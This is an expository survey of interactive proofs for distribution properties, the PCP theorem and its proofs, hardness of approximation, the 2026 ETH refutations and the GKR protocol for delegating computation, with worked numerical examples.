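A prover can't reduce the number of samples needed when the claim is that the distribution is uniform. The verifier knows how an honest prover would behave in that case, so it can simulate the prover itself. This turns any protocol into a test that uses the same number of samples without a prover, so the protocol needs at least as many samples as the best such test.

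This argument fails for the opposite claim, that a distribution is far from uniform, because the verifier doesn't know what an honest prover would know. Herman and Rothblum noted that this claim is much easier to verify, and *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) built on the difference. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send the prover a sample from the data or a uniformly random value, and the prover has to say which it received.

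If the data uses only half of the possible values, the honest prover answers "data" for values in that half and "random" for the others. It is always right about data and right about half of the random values, so it succeeds 75% of the time. If the data is uniform, no prover can do better than 50%. If the data is within *statistical distance* 10% of uniform, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than 10 percentage points, no prover can do better than 55%. A verifier who runs 231 rounds and accepts if the prover succeeds in at least 65% of them errs at most 1% of the time in each of these cases. The verifier needs at most 231 samples, whatever the size of N.

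The following table gives the number of samples, ignoring constant factors and, in the last column, logarithmic factors. The distances in the claims are fixed.

| Claim | Without a prover | With a prover |
|---|---|---|
| The distribution is uniform, not far from it | √N | √N |
| The entropy, or the number of values that occur, is roughly as stated | N/log N | √N |
| The distribution is far from uniform, not close to it | N/log N | constant |

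Canonne and colleagues argue that the last claim is often the one that matters in practice. A buyer has little interest in data that looks like uniform noise, and may be unable to collect √N samples of a data set that someone else is selling. They also give a protocol with two provers, who each know only their own data and want to show that their data sets differ. It also needs only a constant number of samples.

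*How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2025) extends the √N bound to every property that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide approximately from a full description of the distribution. The verifier exchanges four messages with the prover and needs about √N/ε² samples, where ε is the gap between the distances from the property that it must accept and those it must reject. Soundness is only computational, because it assumes that the prover can't find two inputs with the same output under certain hash functions. The method can also verify that a model has nearly the lowest error on a data set of N labelled examples, provided the training algorithm runs in polynomial time.

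Verifiers can manage with far fewer samples if they have more control over them. In *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025), the verifier can name two values and ask for a sample restricted to those two. For properties that do not depend on which values have which probabilities, this lowers the number of samples the verifier needs from about √N to a power of log N.

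Here too, the verifier is only guaranteed to catch data that is far from what was claimed. Statistical distance gives little weight to rare values, so a seller could replace 0.1% of the records with harmful ones and move the distribution by at most 0.1%, a change that a verifier with a tolerance of 10% is not meant to detect.

Many of these protocols also require the verifier to send its own samples to a prover it does not trust. In *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) studied protocols that protect these samples with *differential privacy*, which requires that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of each possible conversation only slightly. If the privacy requirement is strict enough, any protocol with one message from each side can be replaced by a public-coin protocol that needs about as many samples.

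Goldwasser and Sipser showed that public coins are as powerful as private ones for ordinary claims, but public-coin protocols can need many more samples when the claim is about a distribution. The protocol in *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* (Herman, 2024) needs about N^(2/3) samples. When N is a trillion, that is about a hundred million, compared with a million for the private-coin protocol. Du and colleagues say nobody knows whether a better public-coin protocol exists.

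## The PCP theorem: checking a proof by reading a few bits

A property tester may accept a table with a few wrong entries, so it is unsuitable for checking an ordinary proof, in which one false step can lead to a false conclusion. In the PCP theorem, the prover instead supplies a longer, encoded version of the proof, called a *probabilistically checkable proof* or PCP. If the claim is false, any text the prover supplies has errors in so many places that a verifier who reads a few random bits has a good chance of noticing.

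The theorem guarantees that for every problem in NP there are constants c and q and a verifier that works as follows. Given a claim of length n, the verifier tosses at most c log₂ n coins, uses them to pick q positions in the proof, and reads only the bits there. It always accepts a correct proof of a true claim. If the claim is false, it rejects with probability at least 1/2, whatever the proof contains. Theorists write this as NP = PCP(O(log n), O(1)), with the number of coins first and the number of bits read second.

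The verifier reads the same number of bits, q, however long the claim is. Its coin flips have only n^c possible outcomes, so across all of them it can read at most q × n^c positions. The proof needs no other positions, so its length is polynomial. Conversely, only problems in NP have such proofs, because a deterministic verifier could treat the PCP as an ordinary certificate and try all n^c coin sequences.

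In the two-prover protocol for NEXP, the verifier in effect reads polynomially many bits of an exponentially long table. In 1991 several groups scaled this idea down to NP. Arora and Safra reduced the number of bits read to less than log n in 1992, and Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy reduced it to a constant later that year.

### Proofs and gaps

Each sequence of coin tosses makes the verifier read q particular bits and then accept or reject, so it defines a constraint on those bits. If the claim is true, some setting of the proof's bits satisfies every constraint, and if it is false, no setting satisfies more than half of them. Conversely, given a list of constraints with such a gap, a verifier can pick one at random, read the bits it involves, and accept if they satisfy it.

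*3-Query RLDCs are Strictly Stronger than 3-Query LDCs* (Gur, Minzer and colleagues, 2025) states the theorem in this second form. It starts from *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether a formula with at most three variables per clause has a satisfying assignment. A polynomial-time procedure turns any such formula into constraints, each on a fixed number of variables. If the formula is satisfiable, all the constraints can hold at once. If not, at most a fraction 1 − ε of them can, where ε > 0 is the same for every formula. Ordinary translations between NP problems do not create such a gap, since an unsatisfiable formula with a million clauses may have an assignment that violates only one.

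The constraints can be turned into clauses. If q is 10, each constraint rules out at most 1,024 combinations of its ten bits, and each ruled-out combination gives a clause with ten variables. Adding some extra variables splits each of these clauses into eight clauses of three, for at most 8,192 per constraint. If half of the constraints fail, at least one clause in 16,384 fails too. The clause-variable game needs formulas of this kind. On a false claim, two provers would win it with probability at most 1 − 1/49,152. This gap is tiny, but it stays the same however long the formula is.

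It also limits how well algorithms can approximate. *MAX-3SAT* is the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. An algorithm that always came within one part in 20,000 of the best assignment would satisfy more clauses on the satisfiable formulas than is possible on the others, so it could tell the two kinds apart. If it ran in polynomial time, P would equal NP. This approximation task is *NP-hard*, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

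### A proof with exponentially many bits

A weaker version of the theorem, which allows exponentially long proofs, can itself be proved briefly using only tools from the earlier sections. The first step is to turn the formula into quadratic equations modulo 2. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "x or y or z" becomes (1 + x)(1 + y)(1 + z) = 0. This equation is cubic, so for each clause the prover and verifier introduce a new unknown u and replace the equation with two quadratic ones, u = (1 + x)(1 + y) and u(1 + z) = 0. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes 800 equations in 500 unknowns.

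Let a₁, …, aₙ be a solution. The honest prover writes two tables:

- L lists the sum, modulo 2, of every possible selection of the aᵢ. It has 2ⁿ entries.
- Q lists the sum of every possible selection of the products aᵢaⱼ. It has 2^(n²) entries.

The verifier makes four checks. It runs the linearity test on L and on Q, with three reads each.

The verifier next checks that Q contains the products of the same solution as L. It draws two random selections r and s and reads L(r) and L(s). Their product is the sum of all aᵢaⱼ with i in r and j in s, which should be an entry of Q. Positions of this form are rare in Q, and a cheating prover could falsify all of them without failing the linearity test often. So the verifier computes the entry by self-correction, as the sum of two entries that are each at a random position, which brings the total to four reads. If Q contains the wrong products, applying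 the argument behind Freivalds' check once for r and once for s shows that the check fails for at least a quarter of all pairs.

Finally, the verifier tests the equations by adding up a random selection of them to get a single quadratic equation. Since a² = a modulo 2, the linear terms count as products too, so one entry of Q contains the value of the left-hand side. The verifier obtains this entry by self-correction, which takes two reads. If the solution violates any equation, it also violates the sum for half of all selections.

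Suppose a prover tries to cheat on the equations a₁ + a₂ = 1 and a₁a₂ = 1, which have no common solution. If the prover writes correct tables for a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, the equation check fails whenever the selection includes the second equation, which is half the time. The prover can avoid this by keeping L but filling in Q as if a₁a₂ were 1. Both tables are then linear and both equations appear to hold, but L(r)L(s) differs from the entry in Q whenever r includes a₁ and s includes a₂. This happens for 4 of the 16 pairs, which is exactly the guaranteed quarter.

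Real cheating tables may also have scattered errors. If each table differs from a linear one in at most 5% of its entries, every read is wrong with probability at most 5%, and the guarantees shrink accordingly:

| Check | Reads | Fault | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is linear | 3 | L is more than 5% from every linear table | at least 5% |
| Q is linear | 3 | Q is more than 5% from every linear table | at least 5% |
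| Q matches L | 4 | Q contains the wrong products | at least 25% − 4 × 5% = 5% |
| The equations hold | 2 | the solution violates an equation | at least 50% − 2 × 5% = 40% |

A false claim always has at least one of these faults, so a round of 12 reads catches it with probability at least 5%. Fourteen rounds, or 168 reads, bring the soundness error below 1/2, and 270 rounds bring it below one in a million. These numbers don't depend on n, but the length of the proof does. For the formula with 400 clauses, Q would have 2^250,000 entries, or about 10^75,000. The table would be too long to write for any interesting claim, but it is useful for very small ones.

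### From exponential to polynomial length

Another construction has polynomial length but requires more reads. *Proving the PCP Theorem with 1.5 proof compositions* (Goldreich, 2025) describes it as a combination of the low-degree test and sum-check. For a formula with 65,536 variables and as many clauses, the prover arranges the variables in a four-dimensional grid with 16 positions along each side (16⁴ = 65,536) and extends the satisfying assignment to a low-degree polynomial A over a larger field. The assignment is correct if a certain sum is zero. Each term of the sum corresponds to one clause and three variables, and is the product of three values of A and a factor that the verifier can compute from the formula. Random-looking coefficients keep the violations of different clauses from cancelling out.

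A clause and three variables have 16 coordinates in total, so sum-check takes 16 rounds. In place of a live prover, the proof lists the polynomial that an honest prover would send after every possible sequence of challenges. The verifier draws all its challenges, looks up the 16 polynomials, and then reads three values of A. It also looks up A's polynomial along a random line to test whether A has low degree. With a field of 1,024 elements, it reads about 500 field elements, or 5,000 bits. In general, the number of bits grows like a power of log n.

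*Composition* reduces the number of bits read to a constant. Once the verifier has tossed its coins, the claim that the 5,000 bits at the chosen positions would pass its check is an NP claim, much smaller than the original. The prover adds an inner PCP of this smaller claim for every possible coin sequence, and the verifier reads a few bits of the one for its own coin sequence instead of the 5,000 bits.

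The inner proof must be about the bits actually in the outer proof. Otherwise the prover could prove that some other 5,000 bits would pass, which is true even when the original claim is false. The inner verifier therefore also reads a few of the outer bits, which makes the inner proof a *PCP of proximity*. Like every property tester, the inner verifier may accept if the outer bits are one change away from passing. The outer proof must therefore be *robust*, meaning that when the original claim is false, the bits the outer verifier selects are usually far from any string that would pass. Arora and colleagues made their outer proof robust with a preparatory step that gathers the reads into a few large blocks, each encoded with an error-correcting code.

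Suppose the outer verifier reads (log n)³ bits. The quadratic-equations PCP for a claim of that length needs about (log n)⁶ coins, because its larger table has a position for every selection of products. Its proof is therefore exponentially long in (log n)⁶, which is longer than any polynomial in n. To avoid this, Arora and colleagues first composed the polynomial-based PCP with itself. The remaining claim's length is only a power of log log n, which is short enough for the quadratic tables.

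In 2025 Amireddy, Behera, Srinivasan, Sudan and Willumsgaard simplified this with a PCP that reads a constant number of bits and tosses only about n^α coins, for any fixed α above 0. For the claim with (log n)³ bits, α = 1/3 gives about log n coins, so a single composition is enough. Goldreich found a different PCP with the same parameters. He arranges the variables in a grid whose number of dimensions stays fixed as the number of variables grows, which makes the sides of the grid and the polynomials in the proof much longer. The proof lists every parity of each polynomial's bits, so the verifier never has to read a whole polynomial. Nearly all of its checks are linear, and it can test a random combination of these with a few reads. The only step that isn't linear is the multiplication of three values of A at the end. For this the prover adds a table of three-way products of bits, which the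 verifier tests much as it tests Q against L. Goldreich counts his construction as half a composition, hence the "1.5" in his paper's title.

### Dinur's gap amplification

Irit Dinur found a very different proof in 2005. It starts from a graph whose vertices need labels and whose edges carry constraints, such as "these two labels must differ". The gap is the smallest fraction of edges that a labelling can violate. If a graph with a million edges can't be coloured with three colours, the best colouring may still violate only one edge, so the gap may be as small as one in a million. Dinur's method roughly doubles the gap repeatedly until it reaches a fixed constant.

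Each round first splits vertices with many neighbours into several copies and adds constraints that require the copies to agree. It then adds edges whose constraints are always satisfied, turning the graph into an *expander*, a graph with few edges per vertex in which random walks quickly spread out. These two steps reduce the gap by a constant factor.

The next step increases the gap by more than that. The new constraints correspond to walks of t steps in the graph. Each vertex gets a much longer label that gives a colour for every vertex within t steps of it. To check a walk, the verifier reads the labels at its two ends and tests whether they agree with each other and satisfy the constraints on the edges along the way. In an expander, the edges of a random walk behave almost like independent choices, so if a small fraction of the edges is bad, a longer walk is proportionally more likely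 to include one. A dishonest prover can write labels that give different colours for the same vertex. Dinur's analysis assigns each vertex the colour that the labels give it most often. This produces an ordinary colouring, which must violate some edges, and the verifier usually finds a fault when it checks a walk that crosses one of them.

The labels are now very large. If every vertex has 10 neighbours and t is 5, a label may contain 73,811 colours. The last step replaces each constraint on two such labels with an inner PCP that uses small labels again. The size of the inner claim does not depend on the size of the graph, so even the quadratic-equations PCP works. This step shrinks the gap by another constant factor, but if t is large enough, the gap still doubles over the whole round.

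Starting from one in a million, about 20 rounds are enough. Each round multiplies the size of the graph by some constant C. A graph that starts with m edges needs about log₂ m rounds, so its size grows by a factor of m^(log₂ C), which is polynomial in m.

### Three bits and the limit of 7/8

Johan Håstad showed in 1997 that reading three bits is enough. For any ε above 0, his verifier accepts a correct proof with probability at least 1 − ε and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2 + ε. With ε = 0.001, twenty runs read 60 bits. Together they accept a false claim with probability below one in a million and reject a correct proof at most 2% of the time.

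Håstad starts from a formula with a gap and the clause-variable game. By Raz's theorem, playing enough copies in parallel makes the provers' chance of winning on a false claim as small as he needs. The proof then contains the provers' answer to every possible question, in an encoding that lists the value of every yes-or-no function of the answer. A three-bit answer takes 256 bits to encode and a six-bit answer takes 2⁶⁴, but these lengths are constants because the number of copies is fixed. The verifier reads one bit from the encoding of one prover's answer and two from the other's, and checks whether their sum modulo 2 is right. It also adds a little random noise to its choice of positions, which stops some badly wrong encodings from passing but also makes a correct proof fail sometimes.

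A test of this kind must sometimes reject correct proofs. If it always accepted them, a true claim would give a system of linear equations with a solution, and Gaussian elimination could determine in polynomial time whether a solution exists. A verifier that reads only two bits has a similar problem. If it always accepts correct proofs, its checks form a formula with two variables per clause, and a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether such a formula is satisfiable.

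Håstad's test gives the exact limit for MAX-3SAT when every clause has three different variables. A random assignment violates a clause with probability 1/8, so it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. The verifier's checks show why nothing better is feasible. Each check, x + y + z = b, can be written as four clauses that each rule out one wrong combination, and an assignment that violates the equation violates exactly one of the four. If about half of the equations must fail, then about an eighth of the clauses must fail too. It is therefore NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction above 7/8 of the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied together, and Håstad proved that this holds even for satisfiable formulas.

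### The unique games conjecture is now a theorem

For many other problems, the best-known limits rested on a conjecture Subhash Khot made in 2002. In a *unique game*, each constraint involves two variables, and the value of one determines the value of the other, as in x − y = 3 modulo 7. Checking whether all the constraints can hold is easy, because trying each value for one variable fixes all the variables connected to it. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes NP-hard if a few constraints may fail. For any small ε and δ, and enough possible values for each variable, it should be NP-hard to tell games in which a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints can hold from games in which at most a fraction δ can.

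OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a formal version in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of it had reached Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, almost four weeks earlier, and that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and described its central encoding as "some alien craziness".

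For some of the main applications, the theorem isn't even necessary. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the results, lists direct proofs that start from established PCP results and bypass unique games. They settle two classic problems, which the table compares with MAX-3SAT:

| Problem | What a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee | What is NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| MAX-3SAT, with three different variables per clause | 7/8 of the clauses | any larger fixed fraction of the best possible number |
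| Max-Cut: split the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them | about 87.8% of the best possible number | any larger fixed fraction |
| Vertex Cover: choose as few vertices as possible so that every edge has a chosen end | at most twice the smallest possible number | any fixed factor below 2 |

The earlier NP-hardness results, which did not assume the conjecture, ruled out only guarantees above 16/17 (about 94.1%) for Max-Cut and below √2 (about 1.41) for Vertex Cover.

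### How long the proof has to be

The polynomial that bounds the proof's length in the original theorem can be large. For the formula with 65,536 variables, the biggest table of sum-check polynomials has 1,024¹⁵ entries, or roughly n⁹. Many later papers try to shorten the proof. Dinur reached *quasi-linear* length, n times a power of log n, by applying gap amplification to an already compact PCP of Ben-Sasson and Sudan. The verifier reads only two symbols, each from a fixed alphabet, but its soundness error is close to 1.

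Repeating the check lowers the error but adds reads. Parallel repetition keeps the number of reads at two, but as Gur and colleagues point out, it makes the proof too long. In 2025 Bafna, Minzer, Vyas and Yun constructed proofs that combine two reads, quasi-linear length and a soundness error as small as one likes. They used *high-dimensional expanders*, which extend the idea of an expander from edges to triangles and larger groups of vertices.

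Gur and colleagues built on this to construct PCPs of proximity with three reads, quasi-linear length and an arbitrarily small error. Earlier constructions needed many more reads or had an error close to 1. The small error applies only if the string being tested differs from every acceptable one in nearly all positions. With a fourth read, they can give guarantees for strings that are closer to an acceptable one.

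### What the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Short PCPs also matter for estimating how much time approximation takes. NP-hardness only implies that a polynomial-time algorithm would make P equal to NP. It does not distinguish a problem that takes n^(log n) steps from one that takes 2ⁿ. To get more precise estimates, theorists assumed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. ETH is the assumption that, for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. An algorithm can still be faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments without violating ETH. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, gives the example of a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps. For 100 variables, that is about 10²¹ steps instead of 10³⁰.

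In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, in 14 million tokens of output. The algorithm is deterministic and also counts the satisfying assignments, and the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than n. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives a bound of 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)) for OpenAI's algorithm, up to a polynomial factor.

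The new algorithms do not affect the hardness results in the table above. Those results show that a better polynomial-time approximation would make it possible to solve NP problems in polynomial time, and the new algorithms take far more than polynomial time. They also leave open whether P equals NP.

Results that assumed ETH are no longer supported. Bafna and colleagues had used their short PCP to show that, under ETH, no algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 for MAX-3SAT, by any fixed margin, in 2^(n/(log n)^C) steps, where C is a constant that depends on the margin. Such an algorithm, applied to the PCP's constraints, would solve 3-SAT faster than ETH allows. Manurangsi had also relied on ETH to prove a strong limit on how close polynomial-time algorithms can come to finding the densest group of k vertices in a graph. The refutation also rules out *Gap-ETH*, a stronger assumption under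 which it takes exponential time just to tell satisfiable formulas from those that are far from satisfiable. The new algorithms do this faster, since they decide satisfiability exactly.

The conclusions of these arguments may still be true, as Computational Complexity notes about results that relied on ETH generally. If C is above 1/2, OpenAI's algorithm is too slow to contradict the bound of Bafna and colleagues. Theorists can also prove slightly weaker bounds from a weaker assumption. Suppose 3-SAT with m clauses takes at least 2^(m^0.99) steps, which is consistent with the new papers. A PCP of quasi-linear length then implies that approximating MAX-3SAT beyond 7/8 takes at least about 2^(N^0.98) steps on formulas of length N. With a PCP of length m², the exponent would be less than N^0.5.

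The algorithms also have no practical effect on 3-SAT so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best bound tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, too many for any computer to store. The algorithms don't speed up every problem in NP either. Translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT introduces so many variables that the best algorithm for it still takes about 2ⁿ steps.

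In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas are their own, though they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore constructions. Their proof makes the refutation much easier for people to check, but the same hardness results lose their support.

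### Can any proof be spot-checked?

The PCP theorem shows that one can check a mathematical proof by looking at a few random places, provided the proof is written in a special form. Popular accounts often omit this condition and describe the theorem as applying to any proof. Spot-checking a few random lines of an ordinary proof will almost certainly miss a single error.

The proof must be completely formal. "This theorem has a proof of at most N symbols in this formal system" is an NP claim because a program can check each step against the system's rules. A journal argument is not such a certificate, since it skips steps that a trained reader can fill in, and formalising those steps can be laborious. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow considers a theorem whose proof comes down to one formula. Claude had little trouble formalising the probabilistic argument,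 which is the hard part. But the proof also needs the fact that a simple combination of parities and "or"s is computable in polynomial time. Fortnow calls this "painfully obviously true" and had left it out of an earlier write-up. Proving it in Lean from the definition of a Turing machine is nevertheless very complicated.

The prover then needs the whole formal proof in order to encode it. If the proof contains a false step, the honest encoding procedure does not produce a valid PCP, but the verifier's test does not locate the false step. The test also does not show whether the prover's original proof was correct. If the theorem is true, the prover can replace a faulty proof with a correct one before encoding it, and the verifier will accept. Acceptance is evidence that some proof exists, but it does not show why the theorem is true.

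The prover must also fix the encoded proof before the verifier chooses which bits to read. Otherwise it could cheat as a single prover can in the clause-variable game. Cryptographic hashing is one way to commit a prover to a PCP that the verifier never receives in full.

The verifier still has to read the whole statement. Changing one clause can make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, so a verifier that skipped that clause could accept a proof of the wrong claim. A verifier that reads only a few bits of the statement can check only that it is close to a true one, which is the guarantee of a PCP of proximity. In 1991 Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy avoided this problem by also encoding the statement with an error-correcting code, but someone has to compute or check that encoding.

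Reading the statement matters for complete formal proofs too. Szeider compared OpenAI's formal theorem about 3-SAT with the one in its paper, and found that the formal version states the intended result correctly but with a weaker bound on the running time. A proof checker could not have detected this difference, because the weaker theorem is also true.

Proof assistants such as Lean check the whole proof instead of sampling it as a PCP verifier does. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how a computer checked all 17 million lines of the November 2026 proof. If one line had been wrong, 459 random lines would have included it with a probability of about 1 in 37,000. Reading 60 bits of a PCP would have given a soundness error below one in a million, but somebody would first have had to break the 17 million lines down into elementary steps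 and encode them, which is more work than checking them once. The full check also has no soundness error, though it relies on the checking program being correct.

A PCP is therefore of little help to someone who has both the formal proof and a computer that can process it. It is useful if the verifier is too weak to process the proof, or if there are so many verifiers to convince that encoding the proof once takes less work than having each of them check all of it.

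## Delegating a computation without cryptography

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, describes a project in which volunteers search ranges of numbers for a rare kind of prime. A dishonest volunteer could skip the tests and report that a range contains none. The organisers could repeat the tests, but then the volunteer has saved them no work. They need a proof that takes much less time to check than the computation takes to run, and that a volunteer can produce without much extra work.

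A PCP is quick to check, but the client would have to store the whole proof or be sure that the server cannot change it once the client starts asking questions. Interactive proofs avoid this problem, but the protocols behind IP = PSPACE need a very powerful honest prover. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) puts that prover's running time at 2^O(s log s) for a computation with s bits of memory. A program with 30 bits of memory has about a billion possible states, so if it stops at all, it stops within about a billion steps. Ignoring constants, proving its answer would take 2¹⁴⁷ steps, or about 10⁴⁴.

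Goldwasser and colleagues therefore studied *doubly efficient* interactive proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does much less work than running the computation would take. The verifier could solve the problem alone given more time, so the proof only saves it work. Soundness must still hold against provers with unlimited computing power.

### From the output back to the input

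The prover and verifier first write the computation as an *arithmetic circuit*, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers from a finite field. The gates form layers, with the output at the top and the input at the bottom, and each gate takes its two numbers from the layer directly below. The circuit's *size* S is its number of gates, and its *depth* D is its number of layers.

As in the proof for NEXP, the protocol encodes each layer's values as a low-degree polynomial, but the verifier cannot compute this polynomial without evaluating the circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues have the prover supply the polynomial's value at one random point and then justify it using the layer below. This repeats down to the input, whose polynomial the verifier can evaluate itself. Because the input determines the correct polynomial for every layer, the verifier needs no low-degree tests.

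For example, a circuit can compute 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 modulo 101 with two layers of gates. The lower layer multiplies 3 by 2 and 5 by 4, and the upper layer adds the products, 6 and 20. The prover claims that the output is 26.

The multiplication gates, labelled 0 and 1, have values 6 and 20. The prover sends the line through these values, 6 + 14X. The verifier checks that the line's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed output, 26, then picks a random number, say 3, and evaluates the line there to get 48. This reduces the claim about the output to the claim that the multiplication layer's polynomial equals 48 at 3.

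The second reduction leads to the inputs. At a point z, the layer's polynomial is a weighted sum of the gate values, with weight 1 − z for gate 0 and z for gate 1. At z = 3 the weights are −2 and 3, and −2 × 6 + 3 × 20 is indeed 48. Each gate value is in turn a product of two inputs. Label the inputs 3, 2, 5 and 4 as 00, 01, 10 and 11, so that the first digit shows which gate uses them. Their multilinear polynomial is W(p, q) = 3 + 2p − q. The prover must now show that

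(5p − 2) × W(p, 0) × W(p, 1)

adds up to 48 over p = 0 and p = 1, where 5p − 2 is the weight of gate p. This is a job for sum-check. The prover multiplies out the expression and sends −12 + 10P + 42P² + 20P³, whose values at 0 and 1 are −12 and 60. The verifier draws 2, where the polynomial is 336 and the weight is 8. It asks for W(2, 0) and W(2, 1), the prover answers 7 and 6, and 8 × 7 × 6 is 336.

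The verifier now has two claims to check instead of one, and in a deeper circuit the number would double at every layer. So it merges the two claims into one, much as Lund and colleagues merged claims about permanents. Along the line of points (2, t), W has degree 1, so if it is 7 at t = 0 and 6 at t = 1, it must equal 7 − t there. The verifier picks t = 4 at random and keeps only the claim that W(2, 4) = 3. It computes W(2, 4) from the four inputs, gets 3, and accepts.

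Now suppose the prover claims an output of 27. With the same challenges, the conversation could go like this:

| Step | True message | Prover's message | Challenge | True value | Prover's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output to products | 6 + 14X | 6 + 15X | 3 | 48 | 51 |
| Products to inputs | −12 + 10P + 42P² + 20P³ | −12 + 13P + 42P² + 20P³ | 2 | 336 | 342 |
| Merging two claims | 7 and 6 | 17 and 4 | 4 | 3 | −35 |

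The prover picks 17 and 4 because 8 × 17 × 4 equals 342 modulo 101. Every check passes until the verifier computes W(2, 4) and gets 3 instead of −35. A false polynomial can agree with the true one at no more than one point in the first step, three in the second and one in the third. As in sum-check, these add up to a soundness error of at most 5/101. With a prime near 2⁶¹, the bound would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. For layered circuits in general, *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* gives a computer-checked probability bound and a conventional proof that connects it to the verifier.

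### How the verifier learns the wiring

In the example, gate p always takes the inputs labelled p0 and p1. Circuits with other wiring need a more general formula, which Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, states in full. If V is a layer's polynomial and W is that of the layer below, then

V(z) = Σ β(z, p) [add(p, a, b) (W(a) + W(b)) + mult(p, a, b) W(a) W(b)].

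The sum runs over every gate p in the upper layer and every pair of gates a and b in the lower one. β(z, p) is the weight of gate p at the point z. "add" is 1 if gate p adds the values of a and b, and 0 otherwise, and "mult" does the same for multiplication. Both extend to multilinear polynomials, which the verifier has to evaluate at a random point at the end of each sum-check.

For regular wiring patterns, a short formula gives the wiring values. More generally, if a program with logarithmic memory can generate the circuit, the verifier can ask the prover for the wiring values and a smaller interactive proof that they are correct. If the circuit has no such description, the verifier has to read all of it, but it can do so before it knows the input, since the points at which it needs the values depend only on its own coin tosses. It can use the results only once, because the prover learns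 the points during the conversation.

### What each side pays

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for a circuit of size S and depth D and an input of length n, the verifier runs in time n times a polynomial in D and log S. The communication is D times a polynomial in log S, and the honest prover runs in time polynomial in S.

A circuit with 100 layers of 2²⁰ gates each has about 105 million gates. By Thaler's accounting, each layer takes 60 rounds of sum-check, with three field elements per round. Merging the two claims takes another 21 elements per layer, so the prover sends about 20,000 elements, or 160 kilobytes. If the field's size is a prime near 2⁶¹, the soundness error is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Apart from evaluating the wiring polynomials, the verifier mainly has to make one pass over the input.

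The saving disappears if the same gates form a tall, narrow circuit. With 16 gates per layer, the verifier would receive 41 numbers for each layer, while evaluating the layer takes only 16 operations. Long computations in which each step needs the result of the last have this shape. The protocol can still save memory. Goldwasser and colleagues show that every problem solvable in polynomial time has a public-coin proof whose verifier needs only logarithmic memory, though that verifier may need as much time as it would take to solve the problem.

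### Long computations with little memory

One can convert a long computation into a shallow circuit, but the standard construction needs 2^O(s) gates for a program with s bits of memory. That number is polynomial in the input length n if s is proportional to log n, but far too large if s is even a small power of n.

Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum solved this case in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (2016). Their protocol covers every polynomial-time computation whose memory is at most a certain small power of n. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, the verifier runs in time almost linear in n, and the number of rounds is constant.

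The prover splits the computation into pieces. For a run of a trillion steps, it could send the memory contents at 99 evenly spaced moments, which leaves 100 stretches of ten billion steps. Splitting the stretches the same way five more times reduces them to single steps. The messages stay short because the memory is small. But proving all 100 stretches separately would save no work, and checking one at random would miss a single false stretch 99% of the time.

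Reingold and colleagues instead prove the stretches as a batch. The verifier sends the same challenges for all of them, and in each round the prover sends only a short checksum of its 100 answers. The proofs must be *unambiguous*, meaning that at each step only one answer leaves the prover a real chance of success. At most one set of answers can match the checksums and differ from the honest answers in only a few stretches. If any stretch is false, that set almost certainly fails, so the prover has to give wrong answers in many stretches to pass, and a small random sample will probably include one of them.

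Berger and colleagues made the first improvement on this result in nearly ten years. For computations with polynomial memory, the 2016 method could handle running times up to n^((log n)^δ), for some δ well below 1/2. Their method handles running times up to n^O(√(log n / log log n)), which is close to δ = 1/2. It also needs much less communication to batch many statements, but each batching step multiplies the number of rounds by a power of the logarithm of the batch size, rather than by a constant as in the older method.

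### Implementations and prover overhead

For a circuit of S gates, a direct implementation of the layered protocol can take the prover about S³ steps, because the formula sums over all triples of gates. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler (2011) reduced this to about S log S in *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs*. The reduction is possible because each gate has only one pair of inputs, so nearly all the triples contribute nothing to the sum.

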